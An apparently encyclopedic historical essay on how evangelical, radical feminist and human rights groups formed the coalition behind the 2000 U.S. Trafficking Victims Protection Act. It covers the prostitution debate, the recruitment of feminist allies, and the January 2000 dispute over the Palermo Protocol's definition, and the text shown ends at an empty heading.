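# The evangelical–feminist coalition behind the 2000 Trafficking Victims Protection Act

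## Background: trafficking, the feminist dispute over prostitution, and evangelical politics in the 1990s

The Trafficking Victims Protection Act of 2000 (TVPA) was the first comprehensive federal law in the United States against human trafficking. It is Division A of the U.S. Congress' *Victims of Trafficking and Violence Protection Act of 2000* (2000), which became law on 28 October 2000. The TVPA strengthened the punishment of traffickers, provided help for their victims, and set minimum standards by which the United States would judge other governments. Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas (2012), in *Underlying Motives, Moral Agendas and Unlikely Partnerships*, interviewed 21 people involved in making the law and concluded that the decisive push came from a left–right coalition of conservative Christians, radical feminist organisations, human rights groups and politicians of both parties. The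 evangelicals and feminists in that coalition had long opposed each other on abortion.

Christian and feminist campaigners had joined forces before, early in the twentieth century, against what they called the white slave trade. Berman, in *The Left, the Right, and the Prostitute*, credits that alliance with the 1910 federal law that banned moving women across state lines for "immoral purposes".

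### What trafficking is

Trafficking means recruiting, transporting, transferring, harbouring or receiving a person by improper means in order to exploit that person. This standard international definition comes from the Palermo Protocol, the United Nations trafficking treaty of 2000. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Global Alliance Against Traffic in Women (GAATW), one of the two feminist networks described below, reproduces it. Improper means include force, fraud, abuse of the person's vulnerability, and payment to whoever controls the person. Exploitation includes forced labour, slavery, servitude and the removal of organs as well as sexual exploitation. If the person is a child, the definition does not require improper means. Trafficking can happen inside a single country.

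Smuggling is a different offence from trafficking. A smuggler breaks immigration law by arranging a person's illegal entry into a country for profit, normally with that person's consent. But if the migrant arrives owing the smuggler money and has to work off a debt that never shrinks, the smuggling has become debt bondage, which GAATW would count as trafficking.

Voluntary migration for work is not trafficking, even when the migrant has no papers. But many trafficking cases begin with a free decision to go abroad, so investigators can tell little from the journey alone about whether a crime has taken place. They have to find out what the recruiter promised, what the person found on arrival, and whether the person could leave.

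The protocol's definition of trafficking lists "the exploitation of the prostitution of others" and "sexual exploitation" among the forms of exploitation. It defines neither term because, according to GAATW, the negotiators could not agree on what they meant. Feminists had already been arguing over the same point for more than a decade.

### The feminist dispute

The older of the two networks, the Coalition Against Trafficking in Women (CATW), grew out of a 1988 conference in New York. According to CATW's Australian branch, CATWA, more than 400 people attended, including Andrea Dworkin, Kathleen Barry, Janice Raymond and the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon. Feminists in the United States had spent much of the 1980s fighting over pornography, and several of the radical feminists involved now turned their attention to prostitution. By 1997 CATW had branches in Asia, Europe, Latin America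 and Africa.

CATW regards prostitution as inherently exploitative and wants to end it, a position called abolitionist in deliberate reference to the campaign against slavery. MacKinnon (2011) sets out the reasoning for this position in *Trafficking, Prostitution, and Inequality*. She says public debate divides the sex trade into bad and tolerable kinds: child and adult, outdoor and indoor, illegal and legal, forced and voluntary, trafficking and prostitution. She thinks these distinctions largely fail under scrutiny. She argues that people enter prostitution because they are poor and have no alternatives left, and that almost none get out. In her view, payment therefore does not prove consent, because "the money coerces the sex rather than guaranteeing consent to it", and the buyer is paying for the submission of someone who would otherwise refuse. Leidholdt (2004), who was CATW's co-executive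 director when she wrote *Prostitution and trafficking in women*, calls prostitution a system of gender-based domination that often includes rape and child sexual abuse.

Abolitionists want criminal penalties for buyers, pimps and traffickers, but not for women in prostitution, who they think should get services and job training to help them leave. CATW supported the Swedish campaigners who won the first such law, which took effect in 1999. It opposes legal brothels and the term "sex work". Raymond (2003), writing for CATW, argued that recognising prostitution as work greatly benefits the industry but does nothing for the women in it.

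The Global Alliance Against Traffic in Women (GAATW) started from different evidence, a study of women who had returned to Thailand after working abroad, some of them in commercial sex. The Foundation for Women, a Thai women's rights organisation, conducted the study between 1991 and 1993. According to GAATW's *History*, the findings were presented to an international audience in 1994, and activists who heard them formed the alliance. The women had set out to earn money and had met various kinds of exploitation along the way. GAATW's founders concluded that feminists should listen to such women before speaking for them.

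The sex workers' rights position grew out of this. It holds that adults can choose to sell sex, often because it is the best of a poor set of options, and that the wrongs are deceit, violence, debt bondage and confinement, whether they occur in a brothel, a private house or a factory. GAATW therefore distinguishes forced from voluntary prostitution and wants trafficking law kept separate from prostitution law. It also blames governments. In a 1997 report with the Dutch Foundation Against Trafficking in Women, it argued that strict border controls and mass deportations do not work, and called for simpler immigration procedures and for rights that do not depend on a migrant's papers.

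Both sides accept that most people who sell sex badly need the money, but they disagree about whether that need invalidates their consent. MacKinnon holds that selling sex for lack of any alternative is not a choice. The rights side answers that poor people make constrained choices all the time, such as sewing shirts for very low pay, and that treating this one as invalid takes away what say they have. Berman, who sides with the critics of abolitionism, cites a 1997 United Nations report on Polish housewives and students who sold sex at weekends to raise their standard of living. The example is evidence against the claim that all prostitution is coerced, but it does not show how common such women are, and MacKinnon's argument is mainly about the destitute.

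Many people in Washington held neither view. One of Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas's informants despised prostitution and thought it inherently harmful, but refused to call it slavery, reasoning that a slave by definition cannot walk away.

### Who counts as a victim

The dispute over how to define trafficking is also a dispute over whom a trafficking law should protect. If a recruiter promised a Ukrainian woman a job as a waitress, then took her passport and put her in a brothel in Western Europe, CATW and GAATW would both call her a victim of trafficking. They would also agree if she had known the work was sex but an endless debt kept her there. They would disagree if she knew what the work was, kept her earnings and could leave when she liked. The abolitionists, who treat all movement into prostitution as trafficking, would consider her a victim and whoever brought her a criminal. GAATW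 would consider her a migrant worker who may need better conditions but does not need rescuing.

A government that adopts the abolitionists' view will target brothels and buyers and judge its success partly by how much prostitution remains. If it adopts GAATW's view instead, it will look for coercion in every kind of work and find many victims, including men, on farms and in kitchens and sweatshops.

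The choice also affects the statistics, which were already poor. In March 1998 the State Department's *Trafficking in Women and Girls* (1998) estimated that traffickers moved one to two million women and girls a year, 10,000 to 100,000 of them for sexual exploitation. That would make the sex trade a tenth of the problem at most. The International Labour Organization's 2005 figures, which Berman cites, put the share at 43 percent. The gap probably reflects definitions and guesswork more than any change in the trade. In the TVPA, the U.S. Congress found that at least 700,000 people were trafficked each year worldwide and that about 50,000 women and children were brought into the United States. Berman (2006) found no strong research behind such worldwide totals.

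### Evangelicals, abortion and human rights abroad

Evangelicals are Protestants who stress personal conversion and the authority of the Bible. In the 1990s white evangelicals were among the most dependable Republican voters, and organisations such as the National Association of Evangelicals, the Family Research Council and Concerned Women for America spoke for them in Washington. Berman quotes an estimate that evangelicals cast about 40 percent of George W. Bush's votes in 2000.

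Evangelicals and feminist organisations disagreed most about abortion. Most evangelical leaders believed that abortion kills a human being and wanted the law to forbid it. Most feminist groups believed that a woman who cannot decide whether to bear a child is not an equal citizen. The dispute continued through the 1990s, and Clinton vetoed bans on a late-term abortion procedure in 1996 and 1997. The two sides also disagreed about contraception, with evangelical organisations promoting abstinence outside marriage and many feminists promoting condoms. Members of the later coalition told Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas that the two sides were too uneasy with each other to sit together happily as one group.

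Evangelicals and radical feminists were much closer on prostitution, though for very different reasons. Evangelicals opposed it as sex outside marriage and a threat to the family, while radical feminists opposed it as men's domination of women. Both rejected the idea of acceptable, voluntary prostitution. By 2001 Wendy Wright of Concerned Women for America was urging governments to keep the phrase "forced prostitution" out of treaties. The Coalition Against Trafficking in Women (CATW) disliked the distinction just as much, because "forced" implies that some prostitution is voluntary.

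Evangelical leaders took up trafficking partly because they were already working on human rights abroad. Reports of Christians persecuted overseas had moved pastors and lobbyists to act, and their campaign, which Michael Horowitz of the Hudson Institute did much to organise, led to the International Religious Freedom Act of 1998. Slavery became part of this work because of Sudan, where people in the south, many of them Christian, were suffering war and enslavement. One campaigner told Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas that pastors and rabbis across the United States were preaching about it. Concern about slavery in Sudan led easily to concern about trafficking.

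Berman argues, less flatteringly, that the image of an innocent girl lured into a foreign brothel appealed to conservative Christians because it seemed to confirm what they already believed about pornography, sexual liberation and women leaving the home. That may well describe what the issue came to mean to part of the movement. But most of her evidence on evangelicals dates from 2002 to 2005, after the law had passed and while a friendly president was in office, so it is weaker evidence of why anyone joined in the 1990s.

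The campaigners also gave as a reason that the left had dropped the subject. One of them told Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas that feminists were "completely stymied" by their quarrel over prostitution. Feminists were indeed divided over prostitution, but the suggestion that nobody else was working on trafficking is hard to reconcile with the Clinton administration's work on it.

### The government's starting point, 1995 to March 1998

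American policy on trafficking is usually traced to the United Nations' Fourth World Conference on Women, held in Beijing in September 1995. *To End Human Trafficking?* (Marshall 2025) describes a 25th-anniversary meeting at which Hillary Clinton, who had spoken in Beijing as First Lady, still traced the policy to that conference. The conference put violence against women on the agenda as a human rights issue. It also made the feminist dispute public. CATW chaired the caucus on violence against women, and the delegates' organisations clashed over whether trafficking could ever be voluntary.

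A month earlier, officers had raided an apartment complex in El Monte, outside Los Angeles, and found 72 Thai garment workers living and sewing behind a fence topped with razor wire. Some had been there for several years. Immigration officials then locked the workers up for being in the country illegally. Because the case involved no commercial sex, it gave Americans an example of modern slavery separate from the argument over prostitution. It also exposed the law's tendency to treat victims more harshly than traffickers, which Congress later described in the TVPA's findings.

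A second gap came from *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), in which the Supreme Court had held that the federal statute on involuntary servitude covered only people kept at work by physical or legal coercion, or the threat of it. Confining workers behind razor wire would meet that test, but breaking their will by psychological pressure might not.

The President's Interagency Council on Women, which Bill Clinton had created in 1995 to follow up on the Beijing women's conference, handled trafficking within the administration. The council formed a senior working group on trafficking, and in November 1997 Hillary Clinton launched a joint information campaign with the European Union to warn women in Ukraine and Poland about traffickers' methods. Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas place the council on the sex workers' rights side of the feminist dispute. One of their informants, from a group in the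 rival coalition, complained that liberal academic feminists had settled the council's definition of trafficking before anyone else could contest it. This is a single account from an interested party, though the official documents are consistent with it.

The main document is the White House memorandum *Steps to Combat Violence Against Women and Trafficking in Women and Girls* (1998), issued on 11 March. The State Department later called it the first presidential directive on trafficking. Its wording, "forced prostitution, sweatshop labor, and exploitative domestic servitude", is closer to GAATW's vocabulary than to CATW's, and it includes labour cases like El Monte alongside sexual ones. Its title and orders mention only women and girls.

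The directive divided the work into prevention, assistance and protection for victims, and enforcement, soon known as prevention, protection and prosecution. For prevention, American diplomats were to warn potential victims abroad and draw up a joint strategy with Ukraine, which had asked for one. For protection, Clinton told the Attorney General to look for ways to keep victims safe and to consider giving temporary or permanent legal status to those who had none. The Attorney General was also to review whether existing criminal laws were adequate and recommend changes. The council would coordinate this work in consultation with nongovernmental groups.

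These instructions to the executive branch could direct officials to carry out reviews, training and publicity, but only Congress could create new crimes or lengthen sentences, and it had not yet done so.

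## How the coalition was assembled, 1998–1999

The religious half of the coalition formed during the campaign for the International Religious Freedom Act of 1998, which dealt with the persecution of believers abroad. Evangelicals, Jews and Catholics learned to work together during that campaign, and an organiser, Michael Horowitz, wanted to use their alliance again.

### The religious freedom campaign

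Horowitz was a Jewish lawyer from New York who started out as a liberal. He taught law at the University of Mississippi, where he was a regular guest at Baptist retreats, and came to think that New Yorkers misjudged Southern Christians. He later told the evangelical magazine WORLD, in an interview titled "The Jews of our time", that watching New York City go bankrupt had made him a conservative. He served in the Reagan administration as general counsel of the Office of Management and Budget, then joined the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank.

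According to Cromartie's March 1999 interview, *The Jew Who Is Saving Christians*, Horowitz became interested in persecuted Christians after he and his wife took in an Ethiopian refugee whose torturers had hung him upside down and poured hot oil over his feet because he would not stop preaching. In July 1995 Horowitz described half a dozen cases of persecution in the *Wall Street Journal*, then worked to persuade American church leaders to act. One of his strongest supporters was Charles Colson, a former Nixon aide who had gone to prison for a Watergate-era crime and later founded Prison Fellowship, an evangelical ministry to prisoners.

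Jewish organisations were uneasy about working with the Christian right. Horowitz told Cromartie that they overcame this, and that the Anti-Defamation League and representatives of Reform and Orthodox Judaism worked with the National Association of Evangelicals, the Southern Baptists and the Catholic bishops. The National Council of Churches, whose members include many liberal Protestant denominations, led the religious opposition. It objected to automatic sanctions on foreign governments, and Religion News Service (1999) reported that the council backed the act only after a late change let the president waive them. Horowitz attributed the liberal churches' absence to their dislike of evangelicals.

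The act set up an independent commission of nine people, with a budget of $3 million a year, to hold hearings and report annually on persecution around the world. The president had to consider its recommendations before deciding on foreign aid. Horowitz said he cared more about this fact-finding than about the sanctions, because he thought American voters would punish politicians who ignored the facts once they were public.

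The campaign also changed how other people saw evangelicals. *Oversexed*, a hostile 2005 account in The Nation, credits the act with establishing the Christian right in the international human rights field. The act gave them a State Department office and an ambassador devoted to their issue, and working with rabbis had made them more respectable. Horowitz, who viewed them more favorably, also thought the cooperation would carry over to other subjects.

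### The choice of trafficking

Coalition members gave different accounts of how they came to work on trafficking. One of Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas's informants said that the 1998 victory created "an appetite for building hard left/hard right coalitions". Another described a deliberate search for a human rights issue that would hold the alliance together. The group settled first on Sudan, which gave the left and the right each a reason to join, and trafficking came next. A third informant said that the group was not really looking for a new project when a member brought it the trafficking issue.

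In March 2000, Christianity Today traced the choice of trafficking as an issue to Horowitz. He had read a headline from Israel about traffickers taking 100,000 women out of Russia and saw another issue on which unlikely partners could work together. This account fits better with recollections that the group was looking for an issue than with recollections that it came across trafficking by chance, though Horowitz may have been looking while others in the group were not.

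In the March 1999 interview, Horowitz described four things he hoped for that year, the third of which was action against trafficking. The others were more press coverage of persecution, a student campaign on Sudan, and a public outcry against a film at the Holocaust Museum that he thought unfair to Christianity. He expected the religious freedom coalition to take up trafficking under the leadership of Colson and Bob Watson of the Salvation Army. He talked of extending women's rights to cover women sold for sex, and of "working with others", but did not name a feminist organisation.

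Horowitz told WORLD that he saw passing a law as a means of building a coalition, while most people see it the other way around. He believed that the effort to pass a law with real force gives people the experience and confidence to act together again, and that the coalition is the lasting product. Melissa Gira Grant, writing in The Public Eye (2018), a magazine that reports critically on the American right, concludes that trafficking was a means to an alliance Horowitz had wanted all along.

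The evidence supports much of Horowitz's theory. The alliance existed first, and its leaders chose trafficking partly because it suited them. But they may also have cared about the issue, and Horowitz had already spent years working on behalf of persecuted Christians without any obvious need to. He also gave his theory in an interview long after the events, when he had two successful laws to explain.

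The alliance's members also had a practical reason for wanting partners on the left. One of them told Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas that if you put together the hard left and the hard right, "you can capture the soft middle". The reasoning was presumably that moderate members of Congress worry about angering organised groups, so they could safely vote for a bill that groups at both ends supported.

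### Recruiting the feminists

Allen Hertzke, a scholar of religion and politics at the University of Oklahoma, gives the fullest account of the recruitment in *Freeing God's Children* (2004). As Grant retells it in *The Public Eye*, Horowitz called a strategy meeting in May 1999 in a private room in the Capitol, and Colson opened it with a prayer. The attendees included Richard Land of the Southern Baptist Convention, Richard Cizik of the National Association of Evangelicals, and William Bennett, a conservative commentator and former education secretary.

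Two of the guests could help get a bill through Congress. Chris Smith, a Republican congressman from New Jersey, had worked with Horowitz on the religious freedom act and was sponsoring the trafficking bill. Dick Armey, the House majority leader, strongly influenced which bills reached the floor, and he promised Smith's bill a vote.

Two other guests came from outside the conservative movement. David Saperstein, a prominent liberal rabbi, had joined the earlier campaign against persecution. Laura Lederer ran the Protection Project, a research group at Harvard's Kennedy School that collected information on trafficking laws around the world. She was the only veteran of the women's movement among the guests Grant lists.

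Lederer's feminist credentials dated from 1977, when she became national coordinator of one of the first feminist organisations against pornography. The next year she helped organise a conference in San Francisco at which Gloria Steinem, Andrea Dworkin and Kathleen Barry spoke, and she later edited *Take Back the Night*, a standard collection of feminist writing against pornography. Dworkin and Barry later attended the 1988 conference from which CATW emerged. Lederer was therefore the only person in the room who could talk to abolitionist feminists as one of their own.

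Horowitz wanted her to bring in women's groups. She thought it best to approach Equality Now, an international women's rights organisation whose founder, Jessica Neuwirth, had once worked at Amnesty International. Equality Now had a connection to Steinem, who could bring in other prominent feminists. Hertzke writes that this happened, and within months the presidents of the National Organization for Women, the Feminist Majority Foundation and even Planned Parenthood had signed a letter that Equality Now organised.

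Each step depended on an existing relationship. Horowitz knew Lederer, Lederer knew whom to ask among feminists, Equality Now had ties to Steinem, and Steinem knew almost everybody. No evangelical leader had to call the president of Planned Parenthood and ask for her help. The choice of Equality Now probably also made cooperation easier. Neuwirth's main concerns included genital mutilation and prostitution, so conservatives could work with her organisation rather than with a group best known for defending abortion.

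News reports from 1999 give a rough date for the recruitment. On 16 June nearly 140 people signed a letter to President Clinton and congressional leaders supporting the bill Smith was then sponsoring with Marcy Kaptur, an Ohio Democrat. Religion News Service described the signers as mostly conservative and called Cizik a key organiser. They included Colson, James Dobson of Focus on the Family and Bill Bright of Campus Crusade for Christ. The few liberals were religious figures such as Saperstein and the evangelicals Jim Wallis and Tony Campolo. The news report mentions no feminist leader.

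In August, Christianity Today's *Alliance Targets Sex Trafficking* (1999) still described evangelical groups as trying to form a coalition with feminists. By 17 September, a public television programme on religion was covering the evangelical–feminist alliance as already established. Lederer's approach therefore seems to have succeeded over the summer. This timing also means that for its first year or so, the campaign was mainly the religious freedom alliance working on a new issue. Religion News Service reported that most of the activists behind the Smith–Kaptur bill had worked for the 1998 act and considered the new bill part of the same moral crusade.

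### What each side wanted

The evangelicals wanted to stop what they regarded as slavery. In the June letter, the signers wrote of each person's "God-given dignity" and of up to two million women and children forced into the sex trade every year, a figure they attributed to sources including the State Department and the United Nations. They also wanted the United States to press other governments to act. The bill proposed a State Department office for trafficking and allowed Washington to cut off nonhumanitarian aid to countries that did not meet minimum standards, unless the president waived the penalty. Cizik expected these provisions to win broad support because they were modeled on the religious freedom act.

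Conservatives took up trafficking partly out of concern for sexual morality. Alicia Peters, an anthropologist cited in The Public Eye, argues that the issue interested Smith and other conservatives more because it involved sex than because it involved coercion. The bill fits her reading, since it covered only women and children in the sex trade and would not have helped the garment workers of El Monte.

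Party politics also played a part. Christianity Today reported that Republicans thought the Clinton administration was vulnerable on the issue. In June 1999, Jay Lintner, a Washington lobbyist for the National Council of Churches, worried that some conservatives believed they had found an issue that would "invigorate the religious right and embarrass the religious left".

Horowitz told Christianity Today that the feminists wanted governments to prosecute pimps and traffickers and leave the women alone. Their longer-term aim was to make prostitution a human rights issue. Neuwirth had left Amnesty frustrated that it did too little about abuses of women, including prostitution. According to a 2026 CATW tribute to Steinem, she thought equality was impossible as long as women could be sold.

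Feminist abolitionists had reason to look for new allies, because opposition to pornography and prostitution had fallen far down the women's movement's list of priorities by the end of the 1990s. The sociologist Elizabeth Bernstein argues that they expected to do better in the field of human rights than they had in arguments with other feminists. The Nation points out that anti-pornography feminists had already worked with moral conservatives on the Meese Commission, the Reagan administration's inquiry into pornography.

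Because Republicans controlled the House, a feminist organisation acting alone could hardly have obtained a promise like Armey's. Without feminist allies, the evangelicals could not easily accuse the Clinton administration of failing women. Each side had something the other could not get elsewhere, though neither seems to have stated the bargain in these terms.

Some human rights organisations and groups that looked after trafficking victims belonged to neither camp and joined simply because they wanted a law that would protect victims and punish traffickers. Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas found that passing a law of this kind was the only goal all the coalition's members shared.

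In the summer of 1999, the sharpest public disagreement over the bill was about sanctions, and it divided religious groups. Lintner called economic sanctions "a form of warfare" and argued that cutting aid to poor countries would deepen the poverty that feeds trafficking. The presidential waiver had satisfied his organisation in 1998, but he now said that using it would make the threat look empty and that not using it would make people suffer. Yet he accepted five-sixths of the bill and planned to meet Cizik and Saperstein to seek a compromise.

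### The working rules

Abortion was the obvious threat to the coalition, so the organisers decided not to discuss it. One of them told Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas that both sides held their views too firmly for any other approach to work. Members could continue campaigning on abortion as long as they kept the issue out of their work on trafficking. Planned Parenthood could go on defending abortion, and Smith, who co-chaired the House Pro-Life Caucus, could go on trying to restrict it.

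Horowitz blamed such quarrels on direct mail. Groups on both sides made money by frightening donors about each other, with conservative letters warning of "baby killers" and liberal ones warning of Christians with concentration camps. In a later interview, he advised opponents of abortion to tell a doctor who supported it that the same concern for vulnerable people lay behind the campaign against trafficking, and then to keep talking. No evidence shows that the coalition's members spoke to each other this way, and most seem to have avoided the conversation altogether.

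The coalition's loose structure let hostile camps avoid meeting. The organisers gave each camp one broker, a person whom the opposing camp also trusted, to carry messages and proposals to and from the others. The study does not identify the brokers because its informants are anonymous, but Lederer's role on the feminist side fits the description, and Cizik's work on the June letter suggests that he did something similar among evangelicals.

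Some member organisations, including one informant's own, also acted as what she called "buffer zones". Her group got on with both wings of the coalition, but many of the groups it worked with wanted to avoid the other wing. It passed on their disagreements so that they did not have to meet. She believed this was what made the coalition work. Unlike a conduit, a buffer is a whole organisation with its own interest in the bill, so it has a reason to prevent conflict even without being asked.

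WORLD's *Coming together for all the right reasons* (2000) seems at first to contradict this distance, because it lists 28 organisations as members of the Initiative Against Sexual Trafficking. They include Equality Now and Concerned Women for America, which was founded as a Christian answer to the National Organization for Women. The US Fund for UNICEF, Freedom House, Feminists for Life and many evangelical denominations are also listed.

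But groups only had to sign to join the list. WORLD describes Equality Now as a consortium that included Steinem and the presidents of two large feminist organisations, though these women had signed a letter that Equality Now organised, a much weaker tie. The two wings also sent separate letters when they protested to the Clinton administration in January 2000. The National Council of Churches is on the list too, which suggests that Lintner and the evangelicals had by then found a way round their quarrel over sanctions.

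These arrangements had drawbacks. If two groups hear about each other only through a broker, neither can easily check what the broker has told the other. Brokers also gain considerable power over the terms, since they decide which disagreements to pass on and how to phrase them. Horowitz called the coalition "amazing, somewhat vulnerable, but remarkably cohesive", and it was vulnerable partly because so few people held it together.

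Members were also silent about prostitution. "We all knew what we were about," one told Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas, "but we weren't ever having these discussions out loud". She was referring to the goal of ending prostitution altogether. Other members said they had not understood this was the aim while working on the bill, and some later left, angry that an anti-slavery movement had become a campaign against prostitution.

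CATW had publicly opposed all prostitution for a decade, and anyone who knew the feminist dispute would have known where Lederer and Equality Now stood. But members did not say how far they meant the trafficking law to serve that cause. A service provider who joined to get shelter and visas for victims could easily have taken the abolitionists' views for a private conviction, and found out only later that they were part of a political programme.

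### The interview study and its limits

Much of what is known about these rules comes from a single study, by Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas, of which groups shaped the TVPA and what motivated them. They searched a congressional database for trafficking hearings held between 1995 and 2000 and found four, with 35 testimonies, speakers and statements. From these they identified 27 people to invite, and interviewed 12. They added nine people who had not testified but whom other informants named as essential to the law.

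Nine of the 21 interviewees were government officials, including congressional staff, nine worked for nongovernmental organisations, two were academics, and one was a journalist. Most interviews lasted more than an hour, and the longest took four and a half hours. Everyone answered the same open-ended questions about trafficking, what legislation should do, and how the TVPA came to be written.

The researchers classified the informants using the Advocacy Coalition Framework, a theory of policymaking in which people form alliances around shared beliefs. They drew up a coding sheet with ten components of a person's basic policy beliefs, coded each informant on them, and used the results to sort the informants into three coalitions.

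The "liberal feminist coalition" was small. It included academics, some human rights organisations and officials connected to the President's Interagency Council on Women, and it wanted a trafficking law that left adults free to choose sex work. Its members said they organised mainly in self-defence, when they realised conservatives were taking over an issue they thought belonged to liberals.

A looser, pragmatic coalition of officials and service organisations wanted effective prosecution and help for victims of every kind of forced labour. Its members were impatient with the argument over prostitution and accused both of the other coalitions of hijacking the issue. One member, who had worked with victims, rejected both the claim that every woman in prostitution can look after herself and the claim that all prostitution is rape. She said her part of the law had tried to "steer this middle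 ground".

The study describes the left–right coalition's primary mission as equating trafficking with prostitution, and radical feminists as the coalition's strongest members. It concludes that more of the people involved were pushing an ideology than trying to help victims.

That conclusion goes further than the interviews can support. Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas do not report how many informants they placed in each coalition, and interviews with 21 people, nine of them chosen on the recommendation of others, cannot establish what most participants wanted. The conclusion also fits poorly with their own finding that members of the left–right coalition had different goals. Some members did not know about the abolitionist goal, so it was the mission of a faction rather than of the whole coalition.

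A related difficulty is that the theory behind the coding assumes shared beliefs hold a coalition together, but the members of this coalition disagreed about a lot. Coding people by belief can show that evangelicals and radical feminists agreed about prostitution, but it is less useful for explaining why a human rights group that did not share that view joined them, or why the coalition survived the disagreement over abortion.

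Time had also affected the informants' memories. The interviews took place in or before 2007, seven or more years after most of the events, and by then the informants had seen what the Bush administration did with the law. Someone who left the coalition in anger over its later direction might well remember the early silence about prostitution as deception. Because the informants are anonymous, no reader can check whether a remark comes from a central organiser or a rival.

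Finally, the paper argues that Congress should remove what it calls anti-prostitution ideology from the law and treat trafficking as a matter of labour and migration. This advocacy makes the commentary less reliable than the quotations, but it does not discredit the interviews. Some of the most damaging statements come from members of the left–right coalition who had no obvious reason to invent them.

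### Hertzke's account

Hertzke tells the story much more sympathetically. He takes the alliance's own description of its purpose at face value in his book's subtitle, *The Unlikely Alliance for Global Human Rights*, and presents the trafficking campaign as a continuation of the earlier work against religious persecution. He also gives names, a date and a room, whereas Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas give anonymous fragments.

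He was close to the people he wrote about. He recalls that Horowitz urged him at their first meeting, in 1998, to "be the chronicler of the movement". Grant treats the invitation as part of Horowitz's effort to turn trafficking into a major issue, and Horowitz understood publicity well enough that he would have seen the use of a sympathetic historian. An organiser who gives a scholar access also has some influence over which meetings the scholar hears about, and is likely to become the central figure in the scholar's account.

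Other sources support Hertzke on the main facts, though. Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas, who have no sympathy for Horowitz's project, also credit Horowitz with building the coalition and trace it to the religious freedom campaign. The 1999 news reports confirm that Cizik, Colson and Saperstein worked for the bill, and Christianity Today independently names Equality Now as an organiser of the feminist effort. The account of Lederer's part in recruiting Equality Now relies more heavily on Hertzke, although her career makes it easy to believe.

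The two accounts differ mainly over motive. Hertzke describes people who put aside their quarrels to help trafficking victims, while Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas describe a coalition whose most determined members used those victims to attack prostitution. Each description could be true of some members. An abolitionist could even see both as true of the same person, since she believed that ending prostitution was how to help its victims.

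## The fight over the definition and the passage of the act, 1999–2000

Members of Congress introduced three main trafficking bills in 1999. Chris Smith and Marcy Kaptur sponsored the one that religious leaders endorsed in June. Senator Paul Wellstone of Minnesota and Representative Louise Slaughter of New York, both Democrats, sponsored another. On 8 November Smith introduced the third, H.R. 3244, with Sam Gejdenson, a Connecticut Democrat. It gained 37 cosponsors, according to the Library of Congress' *Bill Summary & Status*, and eventually became the TVPA.

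### Sanctions, scope and immigration

The first two bills differed most obviously over sanctions. Christianity Today reported in August 1999 that the Wellstone–Slaughter bill would drop most of the penalties in the Smith–Kaptur bill. H.R. 3244 kept the sanctions, which ranged from public criticism to cuts in aid. The Clinton administration strongly opposed them because it thought they left the president too little choice.

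The bills also differed over whom they would help. Smith–Kaptur covered only women and children in the sex trade. H.R. 3244 also covered forced labour by April 2000 at the latest, when the House Judiciary Committee's *Trafficking Victims Protection Act of 2000* (2000) set out a version that included servitude, peonage, slavery and "slavery-like practices" in any kind of work. Garment workers like those at El Monte would now count as victims. The change probably made the bill easier to support for officials and service organisations who thought the argument about brothels had drawn attention away from other victims.

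H.R. 3244 also drew opposition over immigration, because it originally allowed people brought into the American sex trade to apply for asylum. Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican who wanted less immigration, chaired the House subcommittee that would examine this provision. Mark Krikorian of the Center for Immigration Studies, which also favours lower immigration, warned that Congress was gradually turning asylum into a catch-all, especially for women. He complained that feminists and gay rights organisations were using asylum to promote their causes and that evangelicals were doing the same for persecuted Christians. Evangelicals and feminists were therefore on the same side of this dispute, and their opponents were mostly conservatives.

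The House International Relations Committee approved H.R. 3244 on 9 November, the day after Smith introduced it, so he and Gejdenson had probably agreed on most of the text beforehand. The Judiciary Committee did not take it up until April. In the months between, the coalition had its worst public quarrel, over a treaty being drafted outside Congress.

### January 2000

Diplomats in Vienna were negotiating the Palermo Protocol as part of a United Nations treaty on organised crime. The State Department was willing to accept wording that excluded "voluntary prostitution" from the definition of sex trafficking. Christianity Today's *'Odd Couple' Politics*, from March 2000, describes how the two halves of the coalition responded.

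The wording mattered because it would determine what prosecutors had to prove. If the treaty covered only forced prostitution, a recruiter could defend himself by claiming that the woman had agreed to go, and a frightened witness might not contradict him.

On 7 January, Richard Land of the Southern Baptist Convention, Charles Colson and other religious leaders sent a protest letter. They charged that officials regarded selling sex by choice as "a legitimate career option for women". Colson also complained that Hillary Clinton's council on women had accepted the "Netherlands definition", by which he meant treating prostitution as legitimate work.

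The wording did not fully support the letter's claim. A government can leave consensual prostitution out of a trafficking treaty without approving of it. It may think that other laws should deal with prostitution, or that countries with legal brothels would otherwise refuse to sign. In the United States, federal law left most prostitution to the states, and Nevada allowed brothels.

Three days later, Colson and William Bennett published an opinion column in the *Wall Street Journal* that drew attention to Hillary Clinton's part in the policy. She was preparing to run for the Senate in New York, so the column could hurt her campaign as well as put pressure on the negotiators. Horowitz similarly charged that her council would not stand up to feminists who presented prostitution as women's control over their own bodies. Her office denied that she condoned prostitution.

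The feminists sent their own letter the same month. Its ten signers included Gloria Steinem, Patricia Ireland of the National Organization for Women and Gloria Feldt of Planned Parenthood, so it is probably the letter Hertzke credits to Lederer's recruiting. Like the religious leaders, they objected to leaving voluntary prostitution out of the definition, but they argued from the likely effect on prosecutions. WORLD reported that, in letters to both Clintons and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, they said the definition would leave many victims unprotected and "shield many traffickers in the global sex trade from prosecution". Their objection was stronger than the religious leaders' because it did not depend on guessing what the administration thought of prostitution.

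Equality Now, which had helped organise the feminist protest, then criticised its allies. It called the Colson–Bennett column "an outrageous, cynical exploitation of the serious issue of sex trafficking" and accused the two men of trying to manipulate feminist leaders into attacking Hillary Clinton. Other feminists stressed that they did not oppose her or the administration in general.

Within a few weeks, both camps had told the same officials to change the same wording, and one camp had publicly denounced the other for how it did so. The coalition survived, and keeping the letters separate may have helped. If Steinem had signed a joint letter with Colson on 7 January, she would have had to answer for his column on 10 January. Instead, Equality Now condemned the column and continued to support Smith's bill.

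Horowitz was pleased with the feminists' protest. He told Christianity Today that it had hit the administration and some members of Congress "like a blast", because these women were willing to embarrass a government they generally supported. Richard Cizik of the National Association of Evangelicals thought even a defeat in Vienna would help the bill in Congress, since it would "add fuel to the fire".

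### The definition in the Palermo Protocol

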